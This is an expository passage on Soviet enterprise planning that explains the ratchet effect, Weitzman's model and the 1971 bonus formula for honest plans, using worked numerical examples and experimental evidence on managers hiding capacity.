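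### Padding to protect output and padding for comfort

Directors padded their requests partly to keep a reserve, or safety factor, against late deliveries. Suppose a truck plant needs 100 tons of steel a month, but in one month out of four its supplier delivers only 80. A reserve of 20 tons lets the plant work normally through the bad month. A director who wants an easier life may ask for the same 20 tons so that he can tolerate waste or put off repairing an inefficient machine. The two requests look identical and can be told apart only later, by whether the plant keeps the steel for a bad month and replaces it afterwards.

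Kontorovich and Shlapentokh give good reasons to think protection was a major motive. Supply was among the chief problems in a 1970 survey of 241 enterprise directors. Their interviews with 40 emigrants also suggested this, though these were mostly people who had loved their jobs and were proud of what they had done. Harrison and Kim likewise found that managers often spent illicitly obtained money on the factory instead of on themselves. But a reserve that protects one plant can harm others. If the truck plant keeps 20 tons of steel in its yard, another factory may have to stop for lack of it, and its director will ask for a larger reserve next year.

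In the mid-1970s planners set somewhat lower growth targets for output and nearly halved the planned growth of investment. They hoped, among other things, that managers under less pressure would build up stocks more slowly. An easier plan reduces the need for a reserve, but it also gives a director who wants a quiet life less reason to use his inputs well. Harrison and Kim argue that under the looser plans managers kept more of their illicit gains for themselves.

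## What a good year costs later: the ratchet in numbers

A director who makes extra pumps this year earns a bonus for them now and faces a higher target later. His loss depends on how far the target rises, how long the rise lasts and how much he cares about future years. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) combines these factors in a multi-year model that allows for luck and includes an explicit rule for how planners reset the target. The core calculation takes a few lines of algebra.

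### The price of one extra unit

The calculation needs a rule for the bonus and a rule for the next target:

bonus = b × (output − target)

next year's target = this year's target + λ × (output − this year's target)

Here b is the reward for each unit above target, and λ is the ratchet coefficient, the share of this year's excess that planners add to next year's target. Planners may also add a fixed number of units for growth, but they do so whatever the director produces, so it does not affect his choice of output.

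Suppose b is 0.2 rubles and λ is 0.4. A director makes 100 extra units in one year and then goes back to his usual output. He earns an extra 20 rubles, but his next target is 40 units higher, which costs him 8 rubles. In that second year he beats his target by 40 units less than he otherwise would have, so planners add 16 units less to the following target, leaving it 24 units higher than it would have been. The table continues the calculation for later years, and its last column discounts each loss to the year of the extra output at 10 percent interest.

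| Years after the good year | Increase in target, in units | Bonus lost, in rubles | Value of the loss, in rubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 8.00 | 7.27 |
| 2 | 24.0 | 4.80 | 3.97 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 2.88 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 1.73 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| All later years | | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| Total, before rounding | | 20.00 | 16.00 |

The director eventually loses the whole 20 rubles. He still comes out slightly ahead, because he gets the money at once and gives it back over many years. At 10 percent interest, the delay is worth 4 rubles to him.

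In general, one extra unit raises later targets by λ, then λ(1−λ), then λ(1−λ)², and so on. At an interest rate r, a ruble received in one year's time is worth 1/(1+r) today, and a ruble in two years' time is worth 1/(1+r)². The director's future loss is therefore:

bλ/(1+r) + bλ(1−λ)/(1+r)² + bλ(1−λ)²/(1+r)³ + … = bλ/(r+λ)

Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1−λ)/(1+r), so the sum is the first term divided by 1 − (1−λ)/(1+r). Subtracting this loss from the immediate reward gives:

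value of one extra unit = b − bλ/(r+λ) = b × r/(r+λ)

If r is 0.1 and λ is 0.4, the director keeps 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent, of the stated bonus. The next table gives the share he keeps for other values.

| Interest rate r | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 percent | 11 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.1 | 33 percent | 20 percent | 9 percent |
| 0.5 | 71 percent | 56 percent | 33 percent |

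The last column comes closest to planning from the achieved level, under which a patient director keeps almost nothing.

Luck does not change the result. A lucky year also raises later targets, but the bonus pays the same for every unit, so one more unit is worth as much to the director in a lucky year as in an unlucky one.

Suppose extra units become steadily harder to make. The director would need almost nothing to make the first worth his effort, 0.04 rubles for the twentieth, and 0.2 rubles for the hundredth. Without a ratchet, each unit earns him 0.2 rubles, so he makes 100 extra units. When the ratchet leaves him only 20 percent of the bonus, each unit is worth 0.04 rubles to him, and he stops at 20.

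Planners could try to make up for the ratchet by raising b. If they raised it from 0.2 rubles to 1 ruble, this director would keep 0.2 rubles and make his 100 extra units again. But to choose the right rate, they would have to know how much he cares about the future. A less patient director, with r at 0.5, would keep 56 percent of the new rate and make about 278 extra units, far more than planners had meant to pay for.

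### Short stays and lasting improvements

The formula also shows how much a director's expected tenure matters. Suppose he has a 27 percent chance of moving to another post each year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Next year's ruble is then worth about 0.73/1.1, or 0.66 rubles, to him today, roughly the same as if he were certain to stay and the interest rate were 50 percent. With λ at 0.4, he keeps about 56 percent of the stated bonus, while a director who is certain to stay keeps 20 percent at the same 10 percent interest rate.

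If 25 to 34 percent of heavy-industry directors moved on each year, as the mid-1930s figures suggest, they would keep roughly 54 to 62 percent under the formula. Leningrad's long-serving directors of 1962 might have faced a 4 percent chance of moving each year and kept about 27 percent. These calculations use invented values for λ and the interest rate, so they show only how much tenure could matter, but they support Granick's view that the ratchet affected managers more after 1940.

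Moving directors often solves the problem for extra effort in a single year, but it can backfire when a director is considering a lasting improvement. Suppose a better way of casting pump housings would raise output by 100 units every year. Without a ratchet, the director would earn an extra 20 rubles a year for as long as he stayed. With λ at 0.4, the target gradually rises to match the higher output, so he earns an extra 20 rubles in the first year, then 12, then 7.2, and so on.

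| | Director sure to stay (r = 0.1) | Director likely to move (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 extra units once, no ratchet | 20 rubles | 20 rubles |
| 100 extra units once, with ratchet | 4 rubles | 11 rubles |
| 100 extra units every year, no ratchet | 220 rubles | 60 rubles |
| 100 extra units every year, with ratchet | 44 rubles | 33 rubles |

The director who is likely to move keeps a larger share of the reward in both cases. But he values the lasting improvement less, at 33 rubles against 44, because he will probably leave before it has paid him much. If introducing the new method takes effort that either director would value at 40 rubles, only the one who is sure to stay will introduce it.

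### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the director knows λ and that planners never change it, but Soviet directors could be sure of neither. A director who guesses that λ is 0.2 when it is really 0.4 will work harder than the formula predicts, at least until he learns the true value, while one who fears that it is 1 will work less hard than predicted.

It also assumes that targets can fall. Suppose a factory normally makes 1,000 units, which meets its target, and makes 1,100 in one exceptional year. Its next target is 1,040. When output returns to 1,000, the rule requires planners to cut the target by 16 units. If they refuse, the target stays at 1,040 and the director loses 8 rubles every year. At 10 percent interest, losing 8 rubles a year forever is equivalent to losing 80 rubles at once, four times what he gained from the good year. Planners who raise targets readily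 and cut them reluctantly therefore discourage effort much more than the formula suggests.

The planners in this calculation apply their rule without asking why a factory did well. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole examined planners who instead revise the scheme using what they learn from a firm's performance.

The assumption that least fits Soviet practice is that the bonus changes by the same amount for every unit above or below the target, with no fixed sum for reaching it.

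### How a fixed bonus changes the result

In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton (1983) worked out what level of output would earn a manager the largest bonus over time under the ordinary Soviet scheme. They found that the ratchet typically, but not always, led him to produce below full capacity. Their published results cover two periods, but they report that the same conclusions hold over longer horizons. In later work with James Bain, they again concluded that managers would understate their capacity only under certain conditions.

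An invented example shows how this can happen. Four directors each have a target of 1,000 units. Each earns the same bonus as in the earlier examples, 60 rubles at the target plus 0.2 rubles for each unit above it. Next year's target will be 1,030 plus 40 percent of this year's excess, but never less than 1,030, even if a factory does badly. For simplicity, the directors are assumed not to mind hard work and to look only two years ahead.

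| Capacity this year | Capacity next year | Most profitable output this year | Next year's target | Bonus this year | Bonus next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,038 | 64 | 0 |
| 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,025 | 1,040 | 65 | 60 |
| 1,040 | 1,080 | 1,040 | 1,046 | 68 | 66.8 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,110 | 100 | 78 |

Only the director in the second row holds back. If he produced the full 1,040 units he could, his next target would be 1,046, slightly more than he could make. By stopping at 1,025, he gives up 3 rubles now and saves 60 next year.

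The other three have no reason to do the same. The weakest factory cannot reach even the minimum target of 1,030 next year, so its director may as well earn what he can now. The factory whose capacity is growing can meet the higher target anyway. The strongest has enough capacity to meet the new target and keep its fixed bonus. Its director earns 0.2 rubles for each extra unit this year and loses only 0.08 next year.

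These results depend on the details. If planners cut targets after a bad year, the director of the weakest factory might deliberately miss this year's target to get an easy one next year. The strongest factory's target would also keep rising, and after a few more years its director would face the same choice as the director in the second row. This may partly explain why Keren and colleagues found that production at full capacity was unusual, though the ratchet did not always prevent it.

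A fixed bonus can also make a reluctant director work harder. Suppose an extra unit is worth only 0.04 rubles to him after he allows for future targets, and he would rather stop at 980 units. If making 20 more units meets the target and earns him a bonus of 60 rubles, he will probably make them. The fixed bonus raises output to the target, and the ratchet discourages him from going much further.

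Bain and colleagues also showed that planners could use the ratchet to induce managers to reveal how fast their average capacity was growing. This might work, for example, if a manager always hid the same proportion of his capacity, say 5 percent. If his capacity grew from 1,000 units to 1,030 and then to about 1,061, he would report 950 units, then about 979, then about 1,008. Planners still would not know his capacity, but they could see that it was growing by 3 percent a year. The growth rate may be more useful than the level for deciding how much more steel to order, but the reported rate would mislead planners if the manager were increasing the proportion he hid.

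### Experiments with hidden capacity

In a laboratory, unlike a real factory, a researcher can decide each person's capacity in advance and compare it with what he produces.

In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems* (1999), Cooper, Kagel and colleagues had Chinese students and experienced Chinese managers act as firms and planners. A firm with high productivity could earn more in the first period by producing a lot, but planners might then give it a harder target in the second. Many players with such firms learned to produce less in the first period than would have earned them the most in that period alone.

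In theory, the game could settle into a pooling equilibrium, where strong and weak firms produce the same amount, so planners learn nothing from their output, and no player gains by changing his behavior alone. Play moved toward this outcome only gradually and never fully reached it, because some strong firms continued to reveal their strength to planners.

Cooper and colleagues also multiplied the payments by five, and players behaved more strategically from the start. In some sessions the instructions mentioned planners and managers, and in others they left such words out. Mentioning them made participants who were managers more strategic but had little effect on students. This suggests that the managers had learned something from their jobs but did not always recognize the same problem in an abstract game. It also fits Granick's opinion that Soviet directors took some time to notice the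 ratchet.

An earlier experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri (1998) found little sign of the ratchet effect. In the game, as Cardella and Depew describe it in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), one player chose an output quota and another chose how much to produce. Most of the productive players revealed in the first period that they were productive. But the players who set quotas seldom raised them in response, so productive players had little reason to hide their ability. The game may also have been too complicated, and its instructions gave players no realistic context. Chaudhuri's result is therefore weak evidence that people would be honest if a good result did bring a harder target.

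### Why competition matters

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested whether a worker would still hide his ability if he could work elsewhere. In their experiment, a worker chose high or low output, and a firm then effectively chose whether to charge him a high or a low fee for the chance to work. A taxi driver who rents his cab is in a similar position, since the owner might raise the rent if the driver's takings are large.

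When each worker was tied to one firm, many able workers kept their first-period output low to avoid the higher fee. When Charness and colleagues introduced competition in the labor market, the ratchet effect nearly disappeared. Competition among firms gives an able worker a reason to reveal his ability, because another firm may offer him better terms if the first tries to take advantage of him. In the taxi example, a driver with large takings can threaten to rent from another owner. If drivers compete for cabs, one who holds back also risks losing his place to someone better.

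The Soviet state, by contrast, employed every director, so a director could change factories but could not leave for a rival employer. In Roland and Sekkat's model, in *Managerial Career Concerns, Privatization and Restructuring in Transition Economies*, this lack of competition causes the ratchet. Reforms that stop short of privatization do not remove it, because managers still have only one possible employer. Privatization eliminates it by creating competition for managers. Together, the model and the experiment give good reason to think that the Soviet ratchet came partly from the state's position as sole employer and would have been weaker if ministries had had to compete for directors. But the laboratory workers had only two levels of output to choose from, and a new employer could easily use what they revealed. Someone hiring a Soviet director would have found it harder to tell whether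 he was talented or just had good machines and plenty of steel.

### Individual and group targets

Cardella and Depew ran an experiment in which people did real work instead of choosing an output level from a list. They recruited participants from a college database at Texas Tech University and paid them by the piece for a simple task over two work periods.

One group of participants had a fixed rate of pay in both periods. They had no reason to hold back, so Cardella and Depew used their output to estimate what people could produce. Other participants faced a pay cut in the second period if they produced too much in the first, and they produced considerably less than the estimate.

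When the pay cut depended on the output of a whole group, however, participants worked at about full capacity, because each hoped the others would hold back instead. When group members could talk before starting, they held back again.

Suppose planners raise the targets of ten similar factories according to the average excess of all ten. One factory's extra unit then raises its own later targets by only a tenth as much as it would under an individual target. Applying the formula for one director with r at 0.1 and λ at 0.4, its director keeps 92 percent of the bonus instead of 20 percent. But if the ten directors agree to hold back, each has to count the effect of all ten factories on his target, and his share falls back to 20 percent. A group target can therefore restore most of the incentive to work, as long as the factories are comparable and their directors cannot make a deal.

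Holding back in the first period also reduced what people could do in the second, probably because they had practiced less. The formula leaves out this effect. A factory that deliberately makes fewer pumps may also learn less about making them, so some of its hidden capacity may never develop.

### Evidence from workplaces

Older accounts of piece-rate factories often describe workers who produced less than they could, and pressed their colleagues to do the same, because they expected employers to cut the rate if they earned too much. An employer's promise to leave the rate alone did not solve the problem, because he could still reclassify the job or assign new workers to it at a lower rate. These accounts show that the problem was not unique to Soviet planning, but they cannot show how much output was lost.

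In a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer compared planters' output in an ordinary period with their output in a trial period, when low productivity could lead to a higher piece rate later. Cardella and Depew report that the planters produced less during the trial. This is stronger evidence than an interview because it compares the same kind of work with and without a reason to hold back.

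Research on other occupations has produced mixed results. Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck found little sign of the ratchet in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers. Cardella and Depew suggest that the effect may not matter much in modern farming, but that Allen and Lueck's method may also have been unable to detect it, because it assumed that landowners' choice between new and existing tenants was unrelated to the ratchet. Hugh Macartney studied teachers who could earn bonuses if their students' results exceeded a target. He found declines in student performance consistent with teachers trying to avoid harder targets later, but he inferred the teachers' effort from their students' results.

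### Do higher targets prove a ratchet effect?

In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) analysed nine annual surveys of senior managers and executives from 2011 to 2019. They found strong evidence that companies raised targets after good performance. But managers who had done well tended to regard their next target as easier, so the researchers rejected the idea that the ratchet was weakening these managers' incentives.

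Matějka and colleagues argue that the tests in earlier research could find a ratchet effect where none existed. Suppose a sales manager wins a large customer who will keep ordering for years. His sales rise from 1,000 units to 1,100 and stay there, and the company raises his target from 1,000 to 1,040. He can now beat his target by 60 units, whereas before he could only just meet it, but a researcher who looks only at the target may conclude that the company has punished him for doing well. Matějka and colleagues therefore tested whether good performance changed how difficult managers thought their targets were.

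This is a real improvement on counting higher targets, but it can still miss the ratchet. The sales manager's new target is easier, yet if the company keeps adding 40 percent of his excess to it, he loses most of the later reward for his new customer. By the simple formula, with r at 0.1, he keeps only 20 percent of what he would have earned under a fixed target, just like the director with the better casting method. If his good year had come from one exceptional effort and his sales had fallen back to 1,000, the same new target would have felt harder. Whether managers report an easier target therefore depends partly on how long their good results last.

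The surveys are good evidence that success did not usually leave these managers with harder targets, but weaker evidence that the managers lost none of their incentive to perform. Matějka and colleagues reach this stronger conclusion through a model of how managers and companies behave over time, so it depends on how well that model fits.

The result was clearest where successful managers knew more than the company about future performance and where the company could make more credible long-term commitments. This makes sense if a company lets good managers keep part of what they gain and the managers trust it to continue. Executives can also usually look for another employer, and in laboratory experiments that option removed most of the ratchet effect. Soviet directors lacked it, so the surveys are weak evidence of how strongly the ratchet affected them.

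## The bonus formula that rewards an accurate plan

### From Liberman's proposal to the 1971 rules

Soviet economists complained openly about the ratchet well before the state changed the bonus. *Improve Economic Management and Planning* (Liberman, 1962), an article in the Party newspaper *Pravda*, argued that planning from past results put enterprises that worked badly in an easier position than those that used their reserves. Managers had more reason to seek an easy plan, which Liberman called a "good" one, than to work well.

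Liberman wanted the state to assign each enterprise only its output volume, product mix and delivery dates. The enterprise would plan the rest itself, including wages, costs and investment. He anticipated the objection that enterprises' own calculations were usually far below what they could do, so he proposed paying them on a fixed scale according to their profit as a percentage of their capital. Enterprises in roughly similar conditions would share one scale, which would stay in force for years so that good work in one year would not make the next year harder. He would pay more for introducing new products, which tended to depress profits, and somewhat less for long-established ones.

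A lasting scale of this kind would have weakened the ratchet if the state had kept its promise. But the payments depended on the profitability an enterprise achieved, and planners also need an accurate forecast before the year begins so that they can match the supply of tires to the number of trucks.

The 1965 reform adopted part of this program, including its emphasis on profitability. According to *Liberman Reforms*, it also substantially reduced the number of compulsory targets. Kushnirsky quotes the resolution that launched the reform, which admitted that employees had no incentive to use their enterprises' reserves. Even after the reform, directors had a reason to want low targets.

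The economist F. S. Veselkov published a book in 1968 on how to encourage enterprises to accept high targets, and Weitzman recommends it as a guide to the Soviet debate about incentives. The new formula followed in 1971, at the start of the Ninth Five-Year Plan. The periodical *Ekonomicheskaya Gazeta* published the rules, which were compulsory for every enterprise. Weitzman based his model mainly on these rules and a 1972 article, and described the model as an idealization of a real procedure.

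### Three stages and three rates

In the first stage, planners give the enterprise a tentative target and a tentative bonus fund for meeting it. The enterprise can use the fund for several purposes, including bonuses for managers and workers. Planners also announce three rates, α, β and γ. The target could be for the value of output, the rate of profit or labor productivity, but output is the simplest example. Weitzman assumes that the enterprise's inputs and product mix are already fixed.

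In the second stage, the enterprise replies with a target of its own, the counterplan, which may be higher or lower than the tentative one. This becomes its plan. Each unit added to the plan raises the planned bonus by β, and each unit removed lowers it by β:

planned bonus = tentative bonus fund + β × (plan − tentative target)

The third stage comes after production. The enterprise receives α for each unit above its plan, or loses γ for each unit below it:

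if output reaches the plan: bonus = planned bonus + α × (output − plan)

if output falls short: bonus = planned bonus − γ × (plan − output)

The Soviet rules required α to be at least 30 percent less than β, and γ to be at least 30 percent greater. If β is 1, α can be at most 0.7 and γ must be at least 1.3.

Suppose planners give a machine-tool factory a tentative target of 100 lathes and a tentative bonus fund of 50,000 rubles. They set β at 1,000 rubles per lathe, α at 700 and γ at 1,300. The director knows he can make 120 lathes. If he plans for 120 and makes them, the factory earns 50,000 + 20 × 1,000 = 70,000 rubles. If he accepts the tentative target of 100 and then makes 120, it earns 50,000 + 20 × 700 = 64,000. If he plans for 130, the planned bonus is 80,000, but the factory falls 10 lathes short and loses 10 × 1,300 = 13,000, which leaves 67,000.

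The table gives the bonus, in thousands of rubles, for these and other combinations.

| Plan | Output of 100 | Output of 110 | Output of 120 | Output of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 57 | 64 | 71 |
| 110 | 47 | 60 | 67 | 74 |
| 120 | 44 | 57 | 70 | 77 |
| 130 | 41 | 54 | 67 | 80 |

In every column, the bonus is highest where the plan equals the output. Within each row, the bonus rises with output, so a director who has already fixed his plan still gains by producing more. If he planned for 120 lathes and finds during the year that he can make 130, the extra ten add 7,000 rubles to the bonus, compared with the 10,000 they would have added if he had planned for 130.

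### Why the truth pays

The proof rests on the effect of adding one lathe to the director's plan. If the plan is still below what he will produce, the factory gains β for the higher plan but loses the α it would have received for making that lathe above plan, a net gain of β − α, or 300 rubles. If the plan already equals or exceeds what he will produce, the factory gains β but loses γ for the additional shortfall, a net loss of γ − β, also 300 rubles. The director therefore does best when his plan equals his output.

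This works only if 0 < α < β < γ. If α were zero or less, the factory would gain nothing by exceeding its plan. If α were 1,200 rubles, more than β, the director would do better to hide his capacity, because accepting the target of 100 and making 120 would earn him 74,000 rubles, against 70,000 for an honest plan. If γ were only 800 rubles, less than β, he could profit by planning more than he could make. A plan for 200 lathes would earn him 86,000 rubles if he made only 120, and a plan for 300 would earn even more. Soviet economists understood the importance of this order, and Veselkov stressed it in a 1973 article.

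The tentative figures do not affect which plan pays best. If the tentative target were 90 instead of 100, with the same bonus fund, every entry in the table would rise by 10,000 rubles. The director would still choose 120, but the larger bonus gives him a reason to want a low tentative target. Once planners have fixed the tentative figures, the formula pays him most for an honest answer, provided that his answer cannot change them later.

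### When the director is unsure of his output

A real director cannot know in January exactly what his factory will make by December. Suppose he wants the highest bonus on average, and let p be the probability that output will reach his plan. Adding one unit to the plan brings a certain gain of β. With probability p, that unit would otherwise have counted as a surplus, and the factory loses α. With probability 1 − p, it adds to a shortfall, and the factory loses γ. On average, the gain is:

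β − p × α − (1 − p) × γ

The higher the plan, the less likely the factory is to reach it, so this gain shrinks as the plan rises. The director should stop when it reaches zero:

p = (γ − β) ÷ (γ − α)

With rates of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, the probability is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or one half, so the director chooses the median of his forecast, the figure that output is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Multiplying all three rates by ten changes the size of the bonus but not the chosen plan.

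With different rates, the director would choose a different plan. Suppose the director thinks any output between 100 and 140 lathes is equally likely. All three sets of rates in the next table satisfy the Soviet rules.

| α | β | γ | Chance of meeting the plan | Plan he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 | 50 percent | 120 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.2 | 80 percent | 108 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 25 percent | 130 |

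An honest director with the same forecast may therefore report 108, 120 or 130 lathes, depending on the bonus rates. Planners who know the rates can tell which point on his forecast he has reported. If they instead treat 108 as his best guess, they will allot too few electric motors for his lathes. The 30 percent rule put the rates in the right order but barely limited the chance of meeting the plan.

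Even under the rates in the first row, an honest director misses his plan half the time, so his superiors have to accept frequent misses as the normal result of good forecasting. If a ministry also reprimands directors who miss their plans, the true penalty is larger than γ, and directors will report lower figures.

The median can also differ from the average. Suppose a factory is equally likely to produce 80, 115, 120, 125 or 130 lathes, where 80 is the result if its main supplier fails. The average is 114, but the median is 120. Under the rates in the first row, a plan for 120 earns 60,400 rubles on average and a plan for 114 earns about 59,900, so the director reports 120. If ten such factories do the same, planners will expect 1,200 lathes, although the average total is only 1,140. To correct the sum, they would need to know how likely the supplier is to fail, which the reports do not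 include.

Uncertainty also makes the reward for honesty much smaller. A director who is certain of making 120 lathes loses 1,500 rubles if he plans for only 115. One who expects anything from 100 to 140 loses less than 200 rubles on average, out of an expected bonus of 67,000, because the lower plan is often closer to actual output. Planners could strengthen the incentive by increasing all three rates, but bonuses would then vary more from year to year.

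Hildebrandt (1976), in *The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models*, showed that the director's choice has the same structure as a shopkeeper's decision about how much to stock. A newsagent who orders too many papers loses money on the unsold copies, and one who orders too few loses sales. Likewise, a director pays γ − β for each unit by which his plan turns out too high and β − α for each unit by which it turns out too low. Both should stop at the point where

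chance of having gone too high × cost per unit too high = chance of having gone too low × cost per unit too low

With rates of 0.7, 1 and 2.2, the director loses 1.2 in bonus for each unit the plan is too high and 0.3 for each unit it is too low. Because setting the plan too high costs him four times as much per unit, he chooses a plan he will miss only one time in five.

Western economists had written about Soviet bonus formulas before Weitzman. W. A. Leeman discussed them in the *Southern Economic Journal* in 1970, and Michael Ellman commented further there in 1973. Liang-Shing Fan in 1975 and John Bonin in 1976 studied how a bonus could lead a firm to reveal what it knew before it began to produce. Weitzman thought earlier work, including Ellman's and Fan's, was less explicit about the mathematics than his own. His percentile result is an advance for planners because it specifies which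 forecast they should expect.

### Cautious directors report lower figures

The percentile result assumes that directors care only about the average bonus. Most people would rather avoid a large loss, even if an equally large gain is just as likely. A risk-averse director will therefore choose a lower plan.

Suppose a ruble lost in a year when he misses his plan matters twice as much to him as a ruble gained in a year when he meets it. With rates of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, adding a lathe to his plan gains him 0.3 if he meets it and loses him 0.3 if he does not. He counts that loss as 0.6, so he wants to be twice as likely to meet the plan as to miss it. If he expects to make between 100 and 140 lathes, he now reports about 113 instead of 120.

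If planners do not know how cautious he is, they can no longer tell exactly which point on his forecast he has reported. Weitzman shows that they can conclude only that the chance of meeting the plan is at least (γ − β) ÷ (γ − α). This director could report 113, but so could a bolder one who expects between 93 and 133 lathes. Planners who allotted motors based on those reports would give both factories the same number, although one will make seven more lathes than the other on average.

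Risk aversion can also make it harder to predict how a director will respond when planners change the rates. In a comment on Weitzman's paper, Steinar Ekern (1979) showed that the response depends on how the director's dislike of a gamble of fixed size changes as he gets richer. Raising β normally encourages a higher plan. But if the director's plan is below the tentative target, a higher β also reduces his bonus whatever he produces. If having less money makes him more cautious, this pushes his plan back down. Planners might therefore be unable to predict whether a small increase in β would raise his plan, even if they knew every rate in the formula.

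### When extra effort can close the gap

The example so far has assumed that output depends only on luck, but a director can often make up a shortfall by pushing himself and his workers harder. Suppose the extra effort needed for one more lathe is as unpleasant to him as losing 1,100 rubles. The penalty for missing the plan by one lathe is 1,300 rubles, so he will make the effort if he would otherwise fall short, but not to exceed the plan, because a surplus lathe earns him only 700 rubles.

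Missing the plan by one lathe now effectively costs him 1,100 rubles instead of 1,300. Weitzman shows that the percentile formula still applies if this lower cost replaces γ. The formula then gives (1.1 − 1) ÷ (1.1 − 0.7), or one quarter. If ordinary effort produces anything from 100 to 140 lathes, the director plans for 130. Ordinary effort will meet that plan only one time in four. The rest of the time he makes up the shortfall by working harder, so the factory always produces at least 130 lathes.

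This is better for planners than an accurate forecast, because they can order motors for 130 lathes and rely on getting at least that many. The plan is now partly a promise, which the director makes because he knows he can keep it. If extra effort cost him more than 1,300 rubles per lathe, he would pay the penalty instead, and the earlier percentile result would apply. If it cost less than 1,000, he would gain by promising and making more. In practice, each extra lathe would eventually become harder to make, and a director who was certain of his output would stop raising his plan when the next lathe required about 1,000 rubles' worth of effort.

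Hildebrandt found a similar result for enterprises that choose and partly pay for their own inputs. If luck changes output by the same number of units regardless of spending, the enterprise should keep spending until β times the extra output equals its share of the extra cost. For example, if the lathe factory pays half its costs, it should continue until another 1,000 rubles of spending yields only half a lathe. β therefore affects spending and effort as well as the plan. But most Soviet enterprises also needed an official allotment of steel. If a higher plan brings a larger allotment, the director has another reason to raise the plan, which neither calculation includes.

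### What each rate should be

Weitzman advises making β proportional to what a unit promised in advance is worth to the rest of the economy, α to what an unexpected extra unit is worth, and γ to the loss when a promised unit fails to arrive. A director who maximizes his bonus will then also choose the plan that is best for the economy on average, as long as the planners treat that plan as the output that will arrive.

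Suppose that for the tire plant described earlier, a promised tire is worth 100 rubles, an unexpected one is worth only 10, and a missing one costs the economy 400. With bonus rates in these proportions, the plant should choose a plan that it has a 300 in 390, or 77 percent, chance of meeting. Weitzman expects γ to be especially high for raw materials and other basic goods, where one shortage can stop several factories in turn.

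If effort makes no difference, rates of 0.5, 5 and 20 rubles would lead to the same plan as the full social values, because the proportions are the same. But if effort matters, the rates have to equal the full social values. A director who receives only 5 rubles for a tire worth 100 will stop when the next one takes 5 rubles' worth of effort, so the economy will lose many tires that were worth making.

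Full rates would be hard to apply. If the tire plant fell 12,000 tires short, as in the earlier example, it would owe a penalty of 4.8 million rubles. No bonus fund of ordinary size could cover that, and any cautious director would promise very little to avoid the risk. Planners therefore have to choose between strong incentives and penalties that an enterprise can pay.

The 30 percent rule also suited some goods better than others. Suppose a promised saucepan is worth 1 ruble, an unexpected one is worth 95 kopecks, and a missing one costs the economy 1.05 rubles. Rates equal to these values would lead a director to plan for his median output. Rates of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 would produce the same plan, but the director would have less reason to exceed it. If an extra saucepan took 80 kopecks' worth of effort, he would not make it for a bonus of 70, although it would be worth 95 to the economy. Weitzman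 found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analyzed how to set the rates.

### The problem of later years

All these results leave out how this year's performance affects later targets. Weitzman acknowledged that "the dynamic incentive problem is not altogether eliminated by the new model".

He thought the 1971 rules made this problem much less serious. Planners were supposed to set the tentative figures and rates for each year at the start of the five-year plan and not change them until it ended. A director who revealed spare capacity in the first year would not face higher targets as a result until the sixth. At 10 percent interest, a ruble lost five years from now is worth about 62 kopecks today, whereas a ruble lost next year is worth about 91. This protection weakens as the five-year plan nears its end, and in the last year the new targets are only a year away.

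It also depends on planners keeping to the figures they announced. Weitzman noted that the rules contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations. Soviet authorities had also adjusted earlier schemes to reduce differences in bonus funds between enterprises. If they did this regularly, an enterprise that earned an unusually large bonus could expect to lose part of it later. Weitzman called the new scheme a clever innovation but wanted to see how it worked in practice before passing final judgment.

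In another comment on the paper, Vinson Snowberger (1977) began to analyze the problem over two periods, with planners adjusting the next tentative target according to past performance and the firm knowing that they would. At the lathe factory, such adjustments could easily outweigh the reward for honesty. A director who expects between 100 and 140 lathes loses less than 200 rubles, on average, by planning for 115 instead of 120. If the bonus fund stays the same, each lathe that planners add to his next tentative target costs him 1,000 rubles, so he gains by understating his forecast if doing so keeps that target down by even one lathe.

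## When the report also decides who gets the inputs

The proof that an honest plan pays best assumes that the enterprise's inputs and product mix are already fixed, as Weitzman notes in a footnote. Under that assumption, the director of the lathe factory would have the same steel whether he planned for 100, 120 or 130 lathes. But Soviet enterprises drafted their plans and their requests for inputs together, and planners wanted forecasts partly to send materials where they were most useful. If a director's forecast also affects how much steel he gets, he has a reason to distort it even if he has no later targets to worry about.

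### A lie that pays within one year

In an invented example, two plants make the same pump and share 100 tons of steel. Plant A makes 1 pump per ton and plant B makes 1.1. Neither can use more than 60 tons. Planners do not know how productive the plants are, so they ask the directors. The planners then give 60 tons to the plant that reports higher productivity and 40 tons to the other, and set each plant's output plan at its steel multiplied by its reported productivity.

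The bonus rates are again 0.7, 1 and 1.3 rubles. Both plants have a tentative target of 50 pumps and a tentative bonus fund of 50 rubles, whatever they report, so each plant's planned bonus in rubles equals the number of pumps in its plan. Plant B reports honestly.

| | A reports 1 pump per ton | A reports 1.2 pumps per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Steel for A, in tons | 40 | 60 |
| A's plan | 40 | 72 |
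| A's output | 40 | 60 |
| A's bonus, in rubles | 40 | 56.4 |
| Steel for B, in tons | 60 | 40 |
| B's output | 66 | 44 |
| B's bonus, in rubles | 66 | 44 |
| Total output planners expect | 106 | 116 |
| Total output they get | 106 | 104 |

By exaggerating, A's director raises his bonus from 40 rubles to 72 − 1.3 × 12 = 56.4, although he misses his plan by 12 pumps. The formula still penalizes the lie, since an honest plan with the same 60 tons of steel would have earned him 60 rubles, or 3.6 more. But the extra 20 tons are worth 20 rubles to him, and he loses none of his bonus for the 22 pumps that B can no longer make.

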